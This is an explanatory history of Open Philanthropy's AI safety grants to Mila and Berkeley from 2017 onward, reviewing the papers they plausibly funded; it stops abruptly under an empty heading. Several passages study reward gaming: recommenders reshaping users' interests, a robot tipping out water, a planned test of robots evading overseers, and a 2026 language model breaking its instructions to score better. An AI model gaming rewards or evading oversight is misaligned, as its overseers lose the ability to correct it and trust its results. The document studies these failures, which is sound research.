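In July 2017, two months after its main grant to Liang, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the institute at the Université de Montréal. According to Good Ventures, he and his co-investigators there received $1.6 million, or $400,000 a year. Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, associate members of the institute at McGill University, shared the remaining $800,000, or $200,000 a year.

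The professors had not asked for more, because the institute was already fairly well funded. That makes the grant harder to justify by the research alone, since the lab could have paid for some safety projects itself. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) justified the grant largely by its potential influence on researchers. Many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent some time in Bengio's lab before joining other universities or companies, and any who became interested in safety there would take that interest with them. Open Philanthropy's staff also expected Bengio to encourage his lab to take part in the AI safety community.

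Bengio had presented several possible research directions, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. Its advisors had reservations about some of them, but Open Philanthropy expected the grant to be worthwhile even if he pursued exactly what he had proposed. It particularly wanted his students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with its advisors and other grantees.

Open Philanthropy planned to decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant. It would probably renew if its advisors and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if it and Bengio better understood each other's views on how the research would be useful. It would refuse if half or more of the money had been spent on unpromising directions, which was an unusually definite threshold for one of these grants. But outsiders can't apply this threshold, because they don't know which directions Open Philanthropy found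 promising.

### David Krueger's part

Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy's staff spoke with Bengio and several of his students, whom they did not name. When the grant became public, one online commenter reported a rumour that David Krueger, a doctoral student at the institute, was among the main people pushing for safety work there. Another said that Krueger was working with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, to help people enter the field, and had set up an online discussion group.

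Krueger was certainly committed to AI safety, and in 2018 he co-wrote a DeepMind research agenda on aligning AI systems by learning what people want. The evidence that he influenced Bengio or helped bring about the grant is much weaker. If the rumour was right, he was already interested in safety before the grant, so his later papers do not show that the grant drew him into the field.

### Safe options at McGill

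Of four papers from Montreal that plausibly resulted from the grant, only *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) mentions Open Philanthropy, thanking it "for funding this work". Precup was one of the two McGill recipients, so the link to the grant is clear.

The paper is about reinforcement learning with "options", courses of action that last many steps. For example, going to the market is an option, while each muscle twitch along the way is a basic action. An option has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each situation. An existing method called option-critic lets an agent learn its own options from its rewards. Jain and colleagues changed it so that the agent would also avoid situations with unpredictable results.

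They measured unpredictability with the temporal difference error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it then found:

δ = r + γQ(next) − Q(now)

Here r is the reward for the latest step, Q is the total future reward the agent expects, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent normally maximises Q. The new agent maximises

Q(s₀, ω₀) − ψ E[δ²]

where s₀ is the starting state, ω₀ is the first option, and ψ controls how strongly the agent avoids surprises.

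The first test was a grid of four rooms with a goal worth 50 points. Ordinary squares gave no reward, while each step onto a patch of ice gave a random reward between −15 and 15, with an average of zero. An ordinary agent therefore had no reason to avoid the ice and took the shortest route across it. Even if an agent knows the average exactly, its squared error on the ice averages 75 per step. With ψ at 0.05, the best value in this test, an option that starts with a step onto the ice loses 3.75 points. The new agent learned to go around the ice, and its total reward varied less from one attempt to the next.

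Jain and colleagues then used three Atari games. The table gives average scores over 100 games after training, and its first row is for the method without the penalty.

| ψ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

The best setting for each game improved the score by 19% in Ms. Pac-Man, 22% in Amidar and 5% in Q\*bert, but no single setting was best in all three. The Q\*bert gain is small compared with the variation between games. When the penalty was too large, the agent became so cautious in Q\*bert that it scored almost nothing.

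Game scores are also weak evidence of safety. The penalty discourages harm only when it is unpredictable. A robot that broke the same vase every time it took a shortcut would soon predict the result perfectly, and its penalty would disappear. The formula also applies only to the agent's first state and option. Jain and colleagues suggested extending it to the whole course of the agent's behaviour.

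The paper is better evidence of field-building. Its two student authors presented their work as AI safety research and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the Berkeley work on inverse reward design. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this kind of connection between grantees.

### Hidden incentives

The Montreal paper closest to alignment has a weaker link to the grant. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, by changing people's interests, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Its designers want only the first, but an accuracy score rewards all three.

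Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learning algorithm does not respond to it. For example, a recommender that learns only from the latest click cannot learn that showing a reader an article today will make that reader more predictable next month. The danger is that an engineer may change the learning algorithm for an unrelated reason and accidentally make it respond to the incentive.

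They built two simple tests for this. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no randomness at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the next loss. If that variance is 1, the program reduces its next expected loss by about four times what it added, by making its task easier rather than by predicting better.

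In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the present round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the present reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is responding to the next round's reward, an incentive that was supposed to stay hidden.

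Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning programs, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. Large populations trained this way often failed. Each learner was still trained only on its present reward, but one that happened to cooperate had probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tended to score higher and be copied at the selection step.

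An agent could fail even without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection mostly followed defection, for a reward of −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was for an agent maximizing only immediate reward.

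The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing a user an article increased that user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than those trained in the ordinary way if they were right more than 60% of the time, and less change if they were weaker. The simulation shows that the choice of training method can increase the change in users even when accuracy stays the same. It cannot show how much real services change people, because Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into it.

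They proposed rotating the learners through several copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices some reward now, the benefit then goes to whichever learner comes next, so selection no longer favours the learner that made the sacrifice. This brought behaviour in the two simple tests close to normal, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

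The paper adds to the problem of objective misspecification by arguing that two systems with the same objective can behave differently because of how they learn, so a designer who checks only the objective may miss the problem. But it is poor evidence of the grant's effect, because Krueger and Jan Leike began the work at DeepMind, and the acknowledgements list safety researchers there and at the Future of Humanity Institute but no funder.

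### Risk extrapolation

Krueger also led *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), written with Caballero and other colleagues and published at a major machine learning conference in 2021. Like the work on worst-off groups by Sagawa and colleagues, it deals with distribution shift, but Krueger's team assumed that the differences between training environments might become more extreme when the model was used.

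Suppose the training data comes from m environments, such as different hospitals, and R₁ to Rₘ are the model's average losses, or "risks", in each. The method minimises

R₁ + … + Rₘ + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

The last term penalises differences between the risks. When β is zero, this is ordinary training. When β is very large, the model must do about equally well in every environment, even if it does worse in the easier ones.

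The paper's main example, Colored MNIST, shows why this is useful. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The digits are also coloured red or green, and colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test.

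To keep the arithmetic simple, let the risk be the error rate. A model that uses only colour has risks of 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.30. Their average is 0.15, so their variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. A model that uses only shape has risks of 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.50 with no variance. The two totals are

- colour: 0.30 + 0.0025β
- shape: 0.50

The method selects the shape model once β is above 80. Ordinary training selects the colour model, and so does training for the worst environment, because the colour model's highest training error is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the shape model. In the test, the colour model's error rises to 0.90 while the shape model's stays at 0.25. The colour model's error differed slightly between the two training environments, which was a sign that colour was unreliable, and the method penalises that difference.

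In the experiment, a model trained with the penalty got 68.7% of the test digits right. Ordinary training got 17.1%, training for the worst environment got 22.3%, and a model given no colour information got 73.0%. Invariant risk minimisation, a rival method, got 66.9%. Krueger and colleagues marked some of these results as coming from settings tuned on the test data, which a real user would not have.

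They also tested the method on four datasets from DomainBed, a standard set of tests. This time they chose the method's settings using only data from the training environments, and it had no clear advantage.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Risk extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS (photographs) | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS (photographs and drawings) | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
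| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

The results were better on two simulated robot tasks with misleading sensor readings, where the team's method beat both alternatives. The team had chosen its settings on a third task.

The paper also proves that equal risks can lead a model to rely on the true causes of what it predicts. In a simple linear system, this requires three different interventions on each input variable, such as fixing it at three different values. Real datasets rarely include such interventions. The proof also assumes that the answer is equally hard to predict in every environment. If one hospital's scans are blurrier, the model can equalise its risks only by doing worse on the clear scans from the others. The method failed in the paper's experiments when the noise in the answers varied between environments.

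The paper's subject and date fit the grant, and Aaron Courville of the institute was an author of the 2020 version. But the paper has no acknowledgements in the usual place before its references, and Open Philanthropy did not list the co-investigators or students the grant supported. The paper may have come from the grant, but the evidence is weaker than for the paper on WILDS from Liang's group.

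### Robustness at a lower cost

Bengio co-wrote the fourth candidate, *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019). Training a model on adversarial examples makes it more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error on ordinary images from 4.4% to 12.3%. The new method also blends pairs of training images and their labels, so that a picture might be labelled 70% cat and 30% lorry. It does this with both ordinary and adversarial images. This reduced the error on ordinary images to 6.5%, while the error under a strong attack was 54.9% with both methods.

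The result was useful because developers are more likely to adopt a defence that reduces accuracy only slightly. But the method was not a general improvement in robustness. On photographs of house numbers, its simplest version had an error of 58.4% under the strong attack, compared with 53.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The acknowledgements list Compute Canada and a Harvard mathematics centre but not Open Philanthropy.

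Little public evidence links the $2.4 million to published research. One paper from the McGill side, which received a third of the money, acknowledges the grant, and three others have looser connections to the institute. None of the four is clearly a product of the $1.6 million that went to Bengio's side. The two universities published a great deal in these years, so other papers may acknowledge the grant, and researchers sometimes leave funders out.

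### No renewal in 2020, and a grant on consciousness

Open Philanthropy lists only two grants to the institute under its original name, the one from 2017 and a much smaller one from November 2021. It lists no renewal for 2020. This does not necessarily mean that Bengio failed the test, since he may not have asked for more money, or the two sides may have continued to disagree about which research was useful. Open Philanthropy funded the institute again in 2024, with a $2 million grant.

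The 2021 grant was for a different subject, AI consciousness and moral patienthood. A moral patient has interests that matter morally for their own sake. The institute received CAN$295,900, then worth $237,931. According to Open Philanthropy's *Mila*, the money was for postdocs, students, publications and workshops, and the partners were the Université de Montréal and the Future of Humanity Institute.

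The grant probably led to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 others, including Bengio and several Montreal colleagues. Its subject, date and institutions all match the grant. The researchers listed the properties that are important in each scientific theory of consciousness they considered, then checked AI systems for them. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with those properties.

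### Bengio's turn to safety

Bengio later became one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, but the timing gives little reason to credit the 2017 grant. He says he changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when he concluded that human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought. That was more than five years after the grant was made and more than a year after its four-year term ended. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI.

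A smaller change in Bengio's views came before the grant. Someone who had spoken to him in about 2014 remembered him as dismissive of AI risk, and thought that a Future of Life Institute conference in early 2017 had changed his mind. By the time Open Philanthropy investigated the grant, its staff found that his views on AI safety overlapped significantly with theirs. This first change may have led to the grant but can't have resulted from it.

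Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, received none of these grants, yet he too began to warn publicly about AI in 2023. Progress in language models is enough to explain why he and Bengio spoke out when they did.

The grant could still have helped less visibly. For four years it gave Bengio a reason to discuss safety regularly with Open Philanthropy, and it gave his students a reason to work on it. He may therefore have known the arguments better when ChatGPT made them seem urgent. One of LawZero's main ideas is to build an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. This resembles the subject of Krueger's paper, because such a system would be unsafe if it learned to make its predictions come true. But the similarity is not evidence of influence, and Krueger was working on the problem at DeepMind as well as in Montreal.

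In 2017, Open Philanthropy counted it as an advantage of the grant that researchers from Bengio's lab went on to work in industry as well as at other universities. Bengio has since moved away from part of that reasoning, and in October 2026 he publicly urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

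## Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, 2017 to 2021

In October 2017, three months after the Montreal grant, Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Berkeley, totalling $1,450,016, for a four-year project under Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. Levine's lab builds robots that learn by trial and error. Dragan, already a member of Russell's centre, studies how robots and people act together. According to Good Ventures, they intended to start by studying how misspecified objectives make a robot misbehave, subtly or overtly.

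### A plan to catch robots misbehaving

In their proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* (2017), Levine and Dragan argued that a simple reward function probably has exponentially more loopholes as a robot's surroundings become more complex. If so, a toy simulation could hide most of the problem. They therefore wanted to study real robots that keep learning over long periods, and they had four questions:

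- How far can present algorithms already abuse or misread simple instructions?
- What problems appear that AI safety researchers have not thought of?
- How well do existing remedies work, such as inverse reinforcement learning?
- Are there simple signs that something is going wrong?

The work had three parts. In the first, the researchers would set tasks with a likely loophole, such as delivering a container of liquid when an empty container is easier to carry. They would also look for odd habits that a robot develops from its own experience. In an earlier experiment of Levine's, a robot learning to grasp objects came to overwhelmingly prefer rubber erasers because early on it had found a good way to pick them up.

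The second part was a study of human oversight in which people would stop a working robot or guide it by hand, and the researchers would see whether and how quickly the robot learned to get around them. This would have tested, on a physical machine, the worry behind the off-switch game. The third part was to improve the remedies.

Six papers by one or both professors show that much of the work went into the third part. None of them reports a robot that learned to evade its overseers, or a long study of robots learning in the open world. Open Philanthropy had left the professors free to change direction, so they broke no promise. But the first two parts were the most unusual in the proposal, and would have produced evidence few other groups were collecting.

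Three of the six papers are acknowledged outputs, but Dragan wrote them without Levine, so the centre's grant may have paid for them. Siddharth Reddy, a doctoral student, wrote the other three with both professors. Those three date from the grant period, and at least two fit the grant's subject, but they list other funders and not Open Philanthropy, so they are probable outputs at best. One US Air Force award supported two of Reddy's papers and one of the acknowledged outputs, which suggests that some of this research would have gone ahead without the grant.

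### A robot that empties the container

The container is a convenient test for all of these methods. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to bring a container of water to the right desk. She gives it 10 points for delivering the container and subtracts 1 point per second. With a full container the robot has to drive slowly and takes 8 seconds, so it earns 2 points. If it spends 1 second tipping out the water, it can drive the distance in 4 seconds and earn 5 points. The robot tips out the water because the reward function gives no points for keeping it.

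One of Dragan's remedies, described in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, combines the rewards that a designer writes separately for each environment. It takes one term for each reward, of the kind used in inverse reward design, and multiplies the terms together. If water matters in only one of five test rooms, the designer has to balance it against speed only in that room.

Ninety people recruited online tried writing a separate reward for each environment, using sliders to set the reward's weights. Thirty worked on a grid and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a vase and a person. On average, they took 51% less time than when they wrote one reward for all the environments at once. Their rewards also had 70% less regret in new environments, where regret is the gap between what the robot achieves and the best it could have achieved. In follow-up experiments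 on a wider range of grids, the reductions were smaller, at 26% for time and 44% for regret. The method helped most when each grid contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every grid contained all five, it did about as well as writing a single reward.

The researchers showed the participants the path that the robot should take, so the participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The study therefore measured how well people turn a known goal into numbers. An engineer who never thought of the water would leave it out of all five rewards, and combining them would not add it.

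### A push that the robot cannot explain

A person standing next to the robot could step in and hold the container upright. Robots can learn from such corrections, but only in terms of the features they measure. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The arm measures its height above the table but not its distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm a little, so it wrongly learns that she wants it to stay close to the table.

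Their solution rests on the idea that people don't waste effort. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot works out the gentlest push, u\*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with her actual push, u:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of joint forces, which is 7 for the arm in the experiments. Suppose ‖u\*‖² is 4. If ‖u‖² is 5, her push was efficient and β is 3.5. If it is 39, β is only 0.1, and she probably had something else in mind. The robot then changes its weights θ by

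θ′ = θ − αw(Φ_new − Φ_old)

where Φ is the total of each feature along the path, before and after the push, and α sets the speed of learning. The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the probability that the push concerned something the robot measures. Earlier methods in effect always set w to 1.

Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm carrying a cup. When they corrected a feature that was in the robot's model, the new and old methods did about equally well. When they corrected something outside the model, regret was significantly lower with the new method. Participants also felt they had less unwanted learning to undo, but they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task. The method keeps a robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it does not teach the robot what the person wanted. In the water example, the robot would not interpret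 the person's grip as a request to drive lower or slower, but it would tip the container again on the next trip.

This partly answers Carey's objection that a robot may be certain of a wrong formula, because a low β indicates that none of the robot's hypotheses fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations and described a serious limit. A person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses and still act in a way that one of them explains fairly well. The robot then attributes the mismatch to slight clumsiness by the person instead of a gap in its hypotheses. The risk grows with the number of goals the robot can represent, because a larger set can explain almost any single action, and only much more human input will expose the error.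 This is a problem for neural networks, which can represent a great many goals.

### When people misjudge the machine

People also make mistakes because they misunderstand the machine they are operating. Suppose the engineer drives the delivery robot by remote control, brakes too late because she underestimates its momentum, and spills the water. A researcher using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could conclude that she doesn't mind spills. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead looked for beliefs about the machine that would make a person's actions sensible.

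In their model, a person in situation s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where the sum covers every available action a′. Q is the value she expects from an action:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

R is the immediate reward, V is the value of the next situation s′, and γ makes later rewards count for less. E averages over the situations she believes will follow. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes her beliefs are correct and infers R. Reddy and colleagues first gave people tasks with a known R and inferred each person's beliefs. They could then hold those beliefs fixed and infer what the person wanted in a new task.

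The method needs either several tasks with different goals or an assumption that the person's beliefs are close to the truth. With only one known task, such as reaching a red square, any button she presses could be explained by a belief that every button leads there.

In one simulation, a program steered a point as if the arrow keys set its speed, when they actually set its acceleration, and the method correctly recovered this false belief. In another, a program pressed the wrong buttons because it had mixed them up. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong reward from the program's behaviour, but an accurate one once it accounted for the program's mistaken beliefs.

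Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. They played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. From their unassisted play, the method inferred that they acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant then worked out where a player expected each key press to take the craft and chose the action that would take it there. With help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched actions 84 times a minute, compared with 18 without help.

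The assistance clearly worked, but that does not prove that the players held false beliefs. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly may also play as if it were slower. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help any slow player. Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that people may know the true physics and still plan with a simpler version. This distinction matters little for landing a spacecraft but more for inferring what people want, which the researchers tested only on simulated users.

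### Sharing the controls

Another way to handle an incomplete goal is to keep a person at the controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a copilot for Lunar Lander that received the state of the craft and the player's key presses, but not the location of the flags. Its reward had a fixed part, which penalised speed and tilt, and a part that depended on whether the round succeeded.

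The copilot estimates the value of each possible action relative to the worst one. It rules out any action worth less than (1 − α) times the value of the best, then takes whichever remaining action is closest to what the player pressed. Suppose four actions are worth 10, 7, 3 and 0, and α is 0.6, the setting in the study with people. The cutoff is 4, so the copilot obeys a player who chooses the action worth 7 but overrides one who chooses the action worth 3. At α = 1 it always obeys, and at α = 0 it takes the action it rates best.

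The researchers first tested the copilot with simulated pilots.

| Simulated pilot | Landed, alone | Landed, with copilot | Crashed, alone | Crashed, with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change actions | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Sometimes presses the wrong key | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Only signals the direction of the flags | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| No pilot | – | 3% | – | 16% |

Twelve people then played an easier version with sturdier landing legs, and all of them landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. The person supplied the goal, but the pairs crashed more often than the copilot did alone.

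Four people also flew a real drone, which had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object known only to the pilot. The copilot always obeyed when the pilot pressed a key and took over when they let go. The pilots learned to turn the camera and leave the landing to the copilot. They did much better with help, although Reddy and colleagues called the evidence from so few people mainly anecdotal.

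If a person shared control of the delivery robot in this way, she could mark each empty delivery as a failure, and the copilot would gradually learn to keep the container level, provided its sensors detected the water. It would have to spill some before it learned, which is acceptable with water but not with something dangerous.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues tried to find such mistakes before the machine acts. Reddy did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and Levine and two DeepMind researchers, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, were also authors. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

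1. An agent moves about at random, and a program learns from the recordings to predict what each action leads to.
2. The program uses these predictions to invent short sequences of behaviour that have not happened.
3. A person labels each step in them as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average becomes the reward function.
5. The program invents new sequences that test this reward function, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. Only then does an agent start acting on the learned reward.

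The method does not choose the sequences at random. It searches for a sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how likely the sequence is according to the learned predictions, and λ sets how realistic it must be. J takes four forms. One favours sequences on which the networks disagree, and another favours those unlike anything the person has labelled. A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which turns up dangerous situations that are rare in ordinary experience. The fourth looks for the highest predicted reward. If the reward function has a loophole, this last search is likely to find it, and the person can then correct it. For the delivery robot, it would invent a quick trip with an empty container, and the engineer would reject it before any real water reached the floor.

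Something similar happened in a simple navigation task. The early examples contained neutral positions near the agent's starting point and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward function wrongly extended this pattern and rated positions beyond the goal even higher. The first high-reward sequences went straight to the far corner, and the error disappeared after the simulated user labelled them neutral.

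The same task had a trap that the agent rarely came near in training but had to get around in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with methods that used feedback only on situations the agent had reached. Those methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

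This test favoured ReQueST, because the researchers had placed the trap where the other methods would seldom find it and had written the rules of movement into the program instead of having it learn them. When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. It outperformed them in a car-racing game, where the program had to learn from images how the car moved. It needed realistic sequences there, because unrestricted ones made no sense visually.

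ReQueST can generate examples of a danger only if it can predict that danger. A program with no recording of a tipped container might not predict that tipping it spills the water, so the first step may have to include a real spill. Reddy and colleagues noted that recordings of safe experts or past failures could replace random movement. All the users in these experiments were programs that gave correct labels. The researchers expected real people to struggle to judge long and complicated behaviour, such as managing a public transport system.

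### From small tasks to language models

Small experiments can show that a mechanism works, and 12 people are enough to detect an effect as large as the copilot's. But most of these participants were young, and the tasks had few features and clear definitions of success. Levine and Dragan argued that loopholes multiply as the surroundings become more complex. A method that closes the only loophole in a small task may therefore miss most of the loopholes in a large one, so the proposal's long studies of real robots would have been valuable.

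In 2025 and 2026, developers were using human judgement to set goals on a far larger scale, mostly for language models. People, or other AI models following written guidelines, compared a model's answers. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model was trained by reinforcement learning to score well on it. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer often replaced the reward model. The judges usually saw answers the model had produced, so this approach was closer to the methods that Reddy and colleagues compared with ReQueST than to ReQueST itself.

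Loopholes in rewards still appear. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) describes training a language model to split a hard problem into smaller ones and then solve them. The researchers at first rewarded each split according to how often the solutions that followed were correct. The model began to solve the whole problem during the splitting stage, against its instructions, because that made the next stage easier. The researchers then switched to a looser reward that required the smaller problems to help only by some minimum amount. On Levine and Dragan's fourth question, this misbehaviour was overt, because anyone who read the output would find a solution where there should have been a list of smaller problems.

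## Abbeel, Tamar, Steinhardt and the smaller grants, 2018 to 2020

Open Philanthropy's next two large awards to professors also went to Berkeley. It gave $1,145,000 in November 2018 for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, and $1,111,000 in December 2019 for Jacob Steinhardt. Each grant ran for three years, while the earlier main grants had run for four or five. Three years is little more than half of a typical American doctorate, so these professors could promise a new student fewer years of funding.

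Open Philanthropy also published much less about these grants than about its earlier ones. It had explained its disagreements with Liang, recorded a forecast for Russell's centre and stated when it would stop funding Bengio. It described the award to Abbeel and Tamar in three sentences, which Dewey, who investigated the grant, reviewed but did not write. Its description of Steinhardt's award is just as short. Neither description contains a forecast, a doubt or a condition for renewal, so outsiders can compare the research only with a short list of topics.

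Steinhardt was a new hire at Berkeley who already worked on AI safety, and Abbeel had belonged to Russell's centre since it opened. Neither grant therefore tested whether funding could draw someone new into the field.

### Plans that a person can look at

Good Ventures describes the purpose of Abbeel and Tamar's award as "interpretable decision making with generative models". A robot trained by reinforcement learning usually turns camera images straight into movements, so nobody can see what it is about to do. Abbeel and Tamar wanted the system to first generate a picture of each stage between the start and the goal. An operator could then look through the pictures and stop the robot before it moved.

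They had already used generative models to make classifiers safer. An ordinary classifier may confidently label a picture that belongs to none of its categories. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017), each category has its own generator, a network that turns random numbers z into images. For a new image x, the method finds the closest image that each generator G_c can make:

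d_c(x) = min over z of distance(x, G_c(z))

It then chooses the category with the smallest d_c. If that distance is large, the image probably belongs to no known category, which is a reason not to trust the system's answer. This was close to one of Liang's topics, models that detect when their answers may be unreliable.

The planning research also began before the grant. *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN* (Kurutach, Tamar et al., 2018) described a way to imagine how a rope could move from one shape to another. The paper, which Abbeel and Russell co-wrote, appeared in July 2018, four months before the award.

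The training data came from a robot that had poked a rope at random while a camera recorded it. The generator receives a pair of abstract states, s and s′, along with random noise, and produces two images, o and o′, meant to look like consecutive photographs. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell these pairs from real ones. The training objective is

min over G, M of max over D of [ V(G, D) − λ I(s, s′; o, o′) ]

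where G is the generator, D is the discriminator and M describes which state can follow which. V measures how well D separates real pairs from generated ones. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the images reveal about the states, and λ sets its weight. Without this last term, the generator could ignore the states and rely on the noise, and a path through the states would then mean nothing.

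Planning has three steps:

1. Find the states whose generated images best match photographs of the start and the goal.
2. Find a path between those states.
3. Turn each state along the path back into an image.

For the rope, training favours small changes from one state to the next, so a straight line between the start and goal states tends to pass through plausible shapes.

Kurutach and colleagues first tested the method on a point moving through simulated rooms. In one test, narrow tunnels joined the left and right halves of two separate rooms. In another, the point had to collect a key before it could pass through a door. The table gives the share of plans that were possible.

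| Method | Tunnels | Key and door | Key barely visible in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal InfoGAN | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| K-means clustering | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Spectral clustering | 9% | 60% | 20% |

The two older methods group observations that are numerically close, including points on opposite sides of a wall, so they planned routes through the wall. When holding the key changed the data only slightly, K-means failed to separate observations with the key from those without it. Causal InfoGAN avoided both mistakes because it learned from which movements had happened.

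Nobody could write an exact rule for whether a picture of a rope was possible, so Kurutach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether two images were consecutive. For each method, they used the classifier to choose the best of 400 candidate plans and to score the result. The new method scored higher than two older generative models on 57 tasks. The comparison was fair, but it measured only how plausible the images were according to the classifier, and no robot carried out the plans.

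### A real rope

A robot did so in *Learning Robotic Manipulation through Visual Planning and Acting* (Wang, Kurutach and colleagues, May 2019), six months after the award. By then Tamar was at the Technion in Israel, though he still wrote papers with Abbeel's students. The new system had a second part, an inverse model, which takes two consecutive pictures and computes the movement that leads from one to the other.

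In a simulation, the system had to push two blocks to new positions. It learned from 30,000 recorded changes, only 2,000 of which were labelled with the action that caused them. It succeeded in 90% of 50 new tasks. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 14% when it learned from the same images and labels, and in 76% when the researchers also gave it the blocks' exact positions and their true distance from the goal. Reinforcement learning often failed by pushing a block off the table, which never happened in the planning system's plans. In another simulation, a wall stood between the block and its goal. The inverse model succeeded in 45% of tasks alone and in 90% when it followed an automatically chosen plan.

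The real rope was much harder. The robot could move it around fixed obstacles in demonstrations, but when the researchers rearranged the obstacles between attempts, only about 15% of the plans looked plausible. In many of the implausible plans, the rope broke in one picture and rejoined somewhere else in the next. The robot successfully carried out about 20% of the plausible plans, or roughly 3% of all plans.

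Wang and colleagues argued that an operator could catch most of these failures by looking at the pictures, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in explaining why that mattered. Inspection would catch the 85% of plans that were visibly wrong, but the robot also failed to carry out four-fifths of the plans that looked right. The pictures show what is supposed to happen, so an operator who approves them is still trusting the inverse model. A dangerous movement between two harmless pictures would not appear in the plan.

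### Unfamiliar obstacles

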